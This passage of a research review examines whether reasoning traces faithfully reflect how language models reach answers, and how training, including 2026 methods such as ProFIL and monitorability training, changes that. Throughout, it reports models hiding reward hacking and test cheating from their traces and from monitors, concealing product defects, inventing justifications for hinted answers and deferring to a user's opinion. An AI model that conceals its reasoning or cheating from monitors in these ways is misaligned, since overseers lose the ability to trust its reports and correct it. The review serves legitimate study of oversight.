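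Some of the traces contained almost no reasoning. The prompt showed the required format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and by the end of training on one logic puzzle, a Llama model was just copying the placeholder. For the smallest Qwen model, longer traces tended to have higher causal importance (a correlation of 0.7). A low score may mean that the trace contained no reasoning to use, as with Lobo and colleagues' repetitive traces.

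A further experiment complicates the explanation. The researchers took eight puzzles on which both metrics had ended near 0 and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning:

| Start of reinforcement learning | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No expert traces | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
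| 64 expert traces | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 expert traces | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without the expert traces and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of traces, so reasoning was useful on these puzzles. The model had not needed reasoning to reach 0.3, but it seems to have relied on a shortcut because it couldn't yet write reasoning that worked better. The expert traces came from a stronger model, so they may also have taught the weaker model something about the puzzles.

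Traces usually improved when accuracy rose a lot. On puzzles, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. That threshold is not sharp, because both metrics also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

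### A count of ideal structures

Fu and colleagues viewed reinforcement learning much more favourably. They argue that it reduces the influence of irrelevant features and strengthens genuine causal links, and they recommend it over imitation where robust reasoning matters. Some of their evidence comes from comparing separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. They also ran before-and-after tests, using the same two edits as on Mistral.

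The first step is to sort each task by whether each edit causes a statistically significant fall in accuracy. In the ideal structure, random reasoning lowers accuracy but a wrong opinion in the question doesn't, so the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the opinion. If both lower accuracy, the structure is called "full connection". If only the opinion does, the model probably already had an answer and used the reasoning to explain it. If neither does, the model may have memorised its answers.

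Starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they trained on maths problems for 2,000 steps. The number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four out of six. They did the same with the base version of the model, where it rose from zero to two. The averages below give each task equal weight:

| Starting model | Training steps | Ideal tasks (of 6) | Accuracy lost to random reasoning (%) | Accuracy lost to a wrong opinion (%) |
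|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0 | 1 | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Instruct | 200 | 2 | 53.0 | 7.7 |
| Instruct | 1,000 | 3 | 63.1 | 12.8 |
| Instruct | 2,000 | 4 | 58.7 | 5.5 |
| Base | 0 | 0 | 41.2 | 56.0 |
| Base | 600 | 1 | 67.8 | 15.1 |
| Base | 1,000 | 0 | 62.8 | 11.1 |
| Base | 2,000 | 2 | 64.9 | 15.4 |

The Instruct model's reasoning did not gain influence. Random reasoning significantly reduced accuracy on all six tasks before training, and on average it reduced accuracy slightly less afterwards. On MATH500, the task closest to the training data, the effect fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. On the addition task it rose from 69.3% to 93.8%, and without that task the average would have fallen by about 8 points. The three tasks that newly counted as ideal did so because the wrong opinion no longer had a significant effect.

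Counting the tasks with an ideal structure also makes small changes look large. LogiQA moved into the ideal group when the accuracy it lost to a wrong opinion fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. FOLIO, another logic task, was in that group from the start despite losing 3.8%. Its loss was not statistically significant because it has only 204 questions, while LogiQA's smaller initial loss was significant because it has 600. In the middle of training, the count kept rising even as the average effect of the opinion got worse, due to a jump to 58% on addition.

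The result also depends on the choice of checkpoint. A measurement after 1,000 steps would show that reasoning had gained a little influence, while one after 200 or 2,000 would show a loss. With only one run from each starting model, these small changes are hard to distinguish from chance.

Other evidence does suggest that the training made the model harder to distract. Fu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the MATH500 problems, such as values for two variables that the question never uses. The Instruct model lost 39% of its accuracy on the altered problems before training and about 17% after 2,000 steps.

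They also report that this sensitivity fell as the number of ideal tasks rose, with a correlation of −0.68 and a p-value of 0.065. That p-value is consistent with a calculation using eight points, which would include the two starting models. A starting model's change from itself is zero by definition, so the evidence for the trend comes from six checkpoints in two training runs.

### Why the two studies disagree

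Both teams started with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. They also used the same training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and favours the better attempts.

The two studies conflict much less when compared on the same quantity. Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the trace. Fu and colleagues' main count also requires the model to ignore a wrong opinion, and for the Instruct model that requirement accounted for the whole improvement. Both studies found that reinforcement learning did not reliably increase the answer's dependence on the trace.

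Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the rest. Yu and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples of a single puzzle and tested on the same puzzle, so a model had ample opportunity to learn a shortcut. Fu and colleagues trained on maths and tested mostly on arithmetic and logic, where a shortcut for the training problems would be less useful. This would explain why the trace became irrelevant on many of the 40 puzzles, while random reasoning still hurt performance on all six tasks at the end of Fu and colleagues' training.

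But on maths, Yu and colleagues' score more than doubled for hard MATH problems, while Fu and colleagues' measure fell on MATH500. The problems differ in difficulty, and so do the edits in what they test. Cutting a trace tests whether the model needs the missing text, while inserting random reasoning tests whether it will follow misleading text. A model that has become better at maths might write longer traces that reach the answer late, which would raise Yu and colleagues' score, and also recover more often from bad reasoning, which would lower Fu and colleagues' measure. Cox and colleagues also got different results from different edits, with misleading traces changing many more answers than an ellipsis did.

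Fu and colleagues measured a large and lasting increase only in the base model, where the accuracy lost to random reasoning rose from 41% to 65%. Nearly all of the increase was on arithmetic. The loss on addition rose from 5% to 98%, while the average for the three logic tasks rose only from 38% to 41%. A base model has had little practice at working through a question and then using the result, so reinforcement learning may have taught it a skill that the Instruct model already had. This is another reason to name the starting model when reporting what reinforcement learning does to reasoning.

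### Hints along the training curve

A trace can influence an answer and still leave out the reason for it, so Anthropic used hint tests to track whether traces mentioned what had influenced the model as training progressed. Its researchers had noticed that traces that omitted a hint the model had used seldom helped it reach its answer. They reasoned that harder problems would make the model use its trace more, and that it would then be more likely to mention what had influenced it. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only the outcome.

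Early in training, the rate at which the model acknowledged hints rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA.

The early gains are relative, so they sound larger than they were. If they were measured up to the plateau, and the 63% gain was on MMLU, the model acknowledged about 17% of hints on MMLU and 14% on GPQA before the training. The improvements would then be about 11 percentage points on MMLU and 6 on GPQA.

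This curve has the right baseline, since it follows one model from the start of the training, but it has no control. It also doesn't show whether the model's answers came to depend more on its traces, as the researchers had proposed. They note that their test questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. Training might have made the traces matter more on difficult problems without changing much on questions the model could answer without them. The plateau is still a reason not to stop such a study early, because ending it during the rise would have made it seem that more of the same training would solve the problem.

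Rewarding outcomes can also produce a model that rarely mentions the hints it uses. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios it admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented a justification for the wrong answer. The released model had mentioned hints 25% of the time on average, but that test used different hints and questions, so the difference can't be attributed to the training alone.

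The curve covers only one model. In Dhoot's Olmo 3 measurements, reinforcement learning left the concealment rate about where preference training had put it.

### Comparing generations of models

All these studies hold the pretrained model fixed, but developers change it between models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that pretraining affects how much a model can do without a trace. Its researchers studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They measured how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains.

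Reasoning without a trace improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase the model's control over its trace. The researchers base their prediction that oversight will get harder on the measures of these two abilities together, though they call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to oversee.

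In the December 2026 forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover argues that other evidence supports the same conclusion. The post reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can later do without a reasoning trace. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. If so, the model could fit more hidden reasoning steps between one written token and the next than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow.

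This makes it risky to compare one generation's finished model with the next and credit the difference to post-training. Here are invented match rates for two generations, with and without a trace:

| Generation | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Newer | 70 | 72 | +2 |

The match rate is 17 points higher in the newer finished model than in the older one, because the rate before post-training rose by 20 points while the effect of post-training shrank by 3. The newer training recipe therefore doesn't explain the increase. The smaller effect may not mean that the newer recipe inherently changes the match rate less, since the rate had less room to rise.

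Using the same questions for both generations doesn't solve this, because the questions are easier for the newer model. To find out whether the newer model uses its reasoning differently, researchers need to give it harder questions, chosen so that both models are about equally accurate without a trace. To find out how far people can rely on traces for a particular job, they should give both models the same questions from that job and accept that a better base model may have made the traces less necessary.

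Outsiders can rarely measure the base model for such a comparison, because few developers release their base models. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks its finished models can complete without a reasoning trace, measured by how long the tasks take a human. OpenAI has already done so.

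## Can training make reasoning more faithful?

Most of the changes in the before-and-after studies were side effects of training for something else. In 2026 several groups trained models specifically to write more faithful traces. To judge their results, we need to know what the training rewarded, what the model scored beforehand, which control the researchers ran, and whether the gain also appears on a test the training did not target.

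### Asking for better reasoning

Training is expensive, so it makes sense to try a different prompt first. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 short texts that the model had to label positive or negative. They measured step necessity by removing one sentence of the trace at a time and counting how often the answer changed.

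When the model was told to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, step necessity rose from 14.1% to 15.4%, and the average trace grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6. The model wrote more about why its steps mattered, but its answers depended on them barely more than before.

Even the 1.3-point rise may be due to chance, because the same model's score with its ordinary prompt varied by more than that between experiments. It scored 14.1% in this comparison, 11.9% in a second, and 10.8% in the main experiment, which used 500 texts. In the second comparison, prompting the model to break down the key indicators one by one raised step necessity to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

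Basu and Chakraborty conclude that prompting can't create faithfulness. Results from one model on one easy task are limited evidence for such a broad claim, and a prompt did help on a different measure in the next study.

### Rewarding traces that predict the model's answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The main version uses hints:

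1. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion. The related question is the same one without the hint.
2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question, the trace and the answer. It predicts the answer to the version without the hint. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the trace to be open about the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
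5. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The cycle then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The score is the G-mean, √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator correctly labels as influenced, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly labels as uninfluenced. A simulator that labeled every answer as influenced would have perfect recall but zero specificity, so it would score 0.

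As a control, a simulator also makes predictions from the answer without seeing the trace. If its score rises too, the answers have become easier to predict, and the improvement may not be due to the traces. After training on science questions from ARC, GPT-OSS 120B's G-mean rose from 61.3% to 83.7% with the trace and from 57.0% to 57.2% without it. On the four main sets of questions, the gains were 31 to 48 points, and the control score again barely changed.

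The gains carried over to new subjects and new hints. After GPT-OSS 20B trained on MMLU questions, its score on medical exam questions rose from 24.7% to 71.8%. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 35% to 70% on hints it had not seen in training.

Prompting did help here. When Hase and Potts described the test in Qwen3-235B's prompt, the model's score rose by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training.

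The method failed on hints that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it incorrect. Qwen3-235B fitted its training examples of these hints perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%.

The method also helped little on general questions. In a second version, a language model wrote the related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better traces, and there was no gain on MMLU.

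Training on hints didn't help with these questions, and training on these questions didn't help with hints. Hase and Potts suggest this is because a model can explain a hint it can see but cannot foresee how someone will later change a question. When they put the hint only in the related question, the model had to guess which hint to discuss.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and gave reasons of its own. They write that this trace doesn't mention the user's opinion, but the version they print does, without saying that it affected the answer. After training, the model argued for yes but still deferred to the user, and now it said so: "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

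Hase and Potts tested new questions and new hints, but only with the kind of prediction test they had used in training. They didn't edit the traces, so their results don't show whether the answers depended more on the traces after training.

### Penalising text after the answer has settled

A trace can also mislead when the model keeps deliberating after it could already have answered. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) use a method called ProFIL to train models to stop doing this.

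They first use early answering to find the earliest step after which the model can give the correct answer, and label every later step "theater". They then train a probe to recognise theater from the original model's activations, and freeze both the probe and that copy of the model.

The rest is reinforcement learning on checkable problems, except that the reward also depends on the reasoning trace. The frozen copy processes each trace that the model in training generates, and the probe scores it. If the average score is too high, the attempt gets no reward, even if its answer is correct.

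Parekh and Goyal report that theater fell by 11% to 100% on four sets of problems. Their baseline had the same reinforcement learning without the probe:

| Problems | Baseline: theater (%) | ProFIL: theater (%) | Relative fall (%) | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 100 | 500 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 7.6 | 72 | 131 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 50 | 500 |
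| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7 | 46.8 | 11 | 68 |

The 100% fall is from three flagged traces to none, and the 50% fall is from eight to four. On ToolUse, the two confidence intervals overlap. Only the programming result is clearly larger than chance would explain, but it comes from a single training run of each kind.

Parekh and Goyal also trained a model on programming with a length penalty. This served as a control because ProFIL had shortened the average trace from 12,382 characters to 11,875, which could have explained its effect on theater. The length penalty shortened traces further, to 11,349 characters, but theater rose to 37.4%. Comparison with the baseline shows that something about ProFIL reduced theater, and the length control shows that shorter traces alone don't explain the reduction.

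This baseline is a control-tuned model, and the main results don't include a score for the model before reinforcement learning. In a side experiment that tried to reduce theater by adjusting activations while the model was writing, theater was 8.0% with the adjustment set to zero. If that figure is for the untuned model, ordinary reinforcement learning more than tripled theater, and ProFIL, at 7.6%, only prevented the increase.

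The same probe was used in training and scoring, so the model might have learned to score well on it without reasoning more faithfully. To check, Parekh and Goyal had GPT-4.1 judge 100 programming traces from each model without any information about the probe. It rated 49% of the baseline's traces and 73% of ProFIL's as faithful. They also relabelled traces with new early-answering tests and found that the probe still separated faithful from unfaithful traces perfectly. This is good evidence that the model did write less theater.

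A reduction in what ProFIL counts as theater is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because ProFIL would also count someone checking a correct answer before handing it in, and that person isn't pretending to reason. Parekh and Goyal accept that their method doesn't show whether the written steps caused the answer. The training may also reduce accuracy, since the final ProFIL model solved 18.3% of the programming problems and the baseline solved 21.4%. The accuracy gain they report for programming comes from the best score during training.

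### Changing what the training can adjust

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, do not change the reward. They want the question to affect the answer only through the trace. A good trace should contain enough to determine the answer and include everything in the question that affects it, and the model should actually use the trace.

They use reinforcement learning with checkable answers and change only the step that adjusts the model's weights, in one of four ways:

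- **Update mask** hides the question from the answer during this step, so the model must predict the answer from the trace.
- **Gradient mask** leaves the calculation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the direct route from question to answer.
- **CoT Gradient** lets only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes.
- **FACT** disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, which makes the shortcut less reliable.

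The control is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. In one experiment, a small Gemma model did arithmetic, and the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. All four changes made it mention the guess much more often.

Jia and colleagues then ran a perturbation test, altering the guess in either the question or the trace and comparing how far each edit shifted the answer. With ordinary training, the question increasingly mattered more than the trace, but with CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace mattered about as much as the question or more.

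In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. They learned to cheat under every training method. With ordinary training or Gradient mask, they almost never showed the table in their traces. The other three methods made the cheating visible much more often.

In the best test of CoT Gradient, Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths problems without hints and was then tested on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. When it did follow one, ordinary training made it less and less likely to mention the hint. With CoT Gradient, the rate of open acknowledgement stayed about level, and the looser measure, whether the hint appeared in the trace at all, levelled off at around 90%. Part of CoT Gradient's advantage therefore came from preventing the decline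 seen with ordinary training.

### Repairing damage and improving a normal model

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) test damaged and ordinary models separately. Monitorability is how well someone can predict what a model will do by reading its trace. Their method rewards traces that are informative about the model's output.

For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The researchers then check how likely the model would be to give each output after each of the traces:

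Reward = [log(probability after its own trace) − log(average probability after all the traces)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose there are four traces and a one-token answer. The answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability were 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be 0, because knowing which trace the model wrote would not help predict the answer.

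The training adds a cap on high rewards, which focuses it on the least informative traces. It also adds a penalty that keeps the model's response to any given trace close to what it was at the start, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The method uses no monitor or labels for bad behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues damaged three models. They trained GPT-OSS 120B to write shorter traces, and trained a coding model to pass its visible tests while hiding any cheating from a monitor. A third model, for customer support, learned from invented documents to conceal product defects and to fear being caught. They also trained an ordinary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on three sets of harmful requests. As a control, they rewarded other copies simply for writing longer traces:

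| Starting model and measure | Before damage (%) | Start (%) | After (%) | Length control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged coding model: cheating caught | – | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Damaged support model: monitor accuracy | 97.8 | 75.4 | 98.4 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary model, HarmBench: balanced accuracy | no damage | 63.8 | 74.6 | 58.6 |
| Ordinary model, StrongREJECT: balanced accuracy | no damage | 68.1 | 73.4 | 64.7 |
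| Ordinary model, SORRY-Bench: balanced accuracy | no damage | 64.5 | 69.8 | 61.4 |

The monitor had to predict from part of the trace whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

The first two rows support the claim that training can repair a damaged model. A method could undo recent damage without improving an ordinary model, so these rows alone would not show that developers should add such training to ordinary models. Repair can also be partial. The support model's monitor recovered fully, but the model still denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, compared with 0.7% before the damage. The coding model has no score from before the damage, so the share of its loss that it recovered is unknown.

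For GPT-OSS 120B, a language model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. Shortening the traces had lowered the score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, and the new training recovered 56% of that loss. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on competition maths, so the paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates these results. The length control also did well, as might be expected when the damage was done by shortening the traces.

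The last three rows support the stronger claim that a normal model can improve. SORRY-Bench is the clearest case because the rate of unsafe responses barely changed (21.9% before, 22.8% after), so the monitor wasn't simply given an easier mix of responses. The traces also became slightly shorter.

For ordinary models, the evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is much weaker. Anwar and colleagues counted the traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the final answer. For the undamaged GPT-OSS 120B, the share of such traces rose from 41.9% to 43.4% or 45.5%, depending on the strength of the penalty, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. For a smaller model answering ethical questions, the share rose from 15% to 18%, but the traces also nearly doubled in length, and longer traces are more likely to include such a passage.

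### When the measure becomes the target

Training a model on a faithfulness score can make the score a worse measure. If developers reward causal dependence of the answer on the reasoning trace, the model may learn to rely more on its trace without the trace becoming a more faithful account of its reasons.

This could happen with the training method that Basu and Chakraborty propose. They remove a random step from the trace and reward the model if its answer changes. A model could earn this reward by becoming fragile, so that removing any sentence changes its answer.

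The researchers tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 maths problems. The average reward was −0.141 with the method, −0.129 with an added safeguard, and −0.343 with training on correct answers alone. They take this as evidence that training can directly increase dependence on individual steps. But they don't report step necessity before and after training. The averages also may not be comparable, because the methods rewarded different things.

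Another of their figures suggests the opposite. They tracked how much removing a step shifted the model's answer probabilities, and the shift stayed at 0.0000035, so the answers barely depended on the steps. The safeguard was supposed to keep this shift above −0.05, but the shift can never be negative, so the safeguard could not have had any effect.

Jia and colleagues found a direct conflict between how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning trace and how often the trace discloses what influenced them. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time and a distilled DeepSeek model 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less, so developers selecting for that dependence score would have chosen the DeepSeek model, which acknowledged the hint less often. The comparison covers only two models, but Jia and colleagues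 stopped relying on that score and instead used the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the trace.

Training pressure on reasoning traces can also make them less faithful outside these experiments. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of cheating that the model left unmentioned in its traces rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. The run was not an attempt to improve faithfulness, but it shows that training can remove mentions of a behaviour from the traces while the model keeps the behaviour.

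The reward that Anwar and colleagues use is also open to the objection. It comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which sets out the gap as an equation:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side is how much the trace Z reveals about the output O, given the question X. The first term on the right is how much the trace reveals about the property Y that a monitor cares about, such as whether the code cheats. The second term is everything else the trace reveals about the output. Training could raise the total while lowering the first term. The paper rules this out only by assuming that training adds information to the trace and never removes any, and it acknowledges that this assumption may not hold in practice.

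Anwar and colleagues answer the objection with several checks. A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into the trace, but when they deleted the copies they detected and ran the monitors again, the gains hardly changed.

A crossed design tested whether training had given the coding model a private encoding, by pairing the old and new versions with each other's traces. If it had, the old version should have done poorly with the new version's traces. Most of the improvement, however, came from traces that the old version could already turn into working programs.

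They also had a language model judge whether each output did what its trace had described. Before training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. After training, its traces more often described the program it actually wrote. This is the best evidence against the objection, because the training did not reward agreement between trace and output. Both agreement and causal dependence rose on the coding and customer-support tasks.

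On the harmful requests, causal dependence did not rise, but the monitors became more accurate. Anwar and colleagues found fewer partial traces in which the model said it would comply and then didn't. A perturbation test alone would have missed this improvement.

These checks compare the trace with what the model did, not with why it did it. A trace could describe a program accurately and still leave out the hint that led the model to write it. Hase and Potts come closer to the reasons because their reward depends on what the model does when the hint is removed, and a trace isn't rewarded just for influencing the answer. But their method works only for influences that someone has thought to remove, and it failed on hints that argue against an option. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains would persist after further training or in a model that was trying to evade its monitor.
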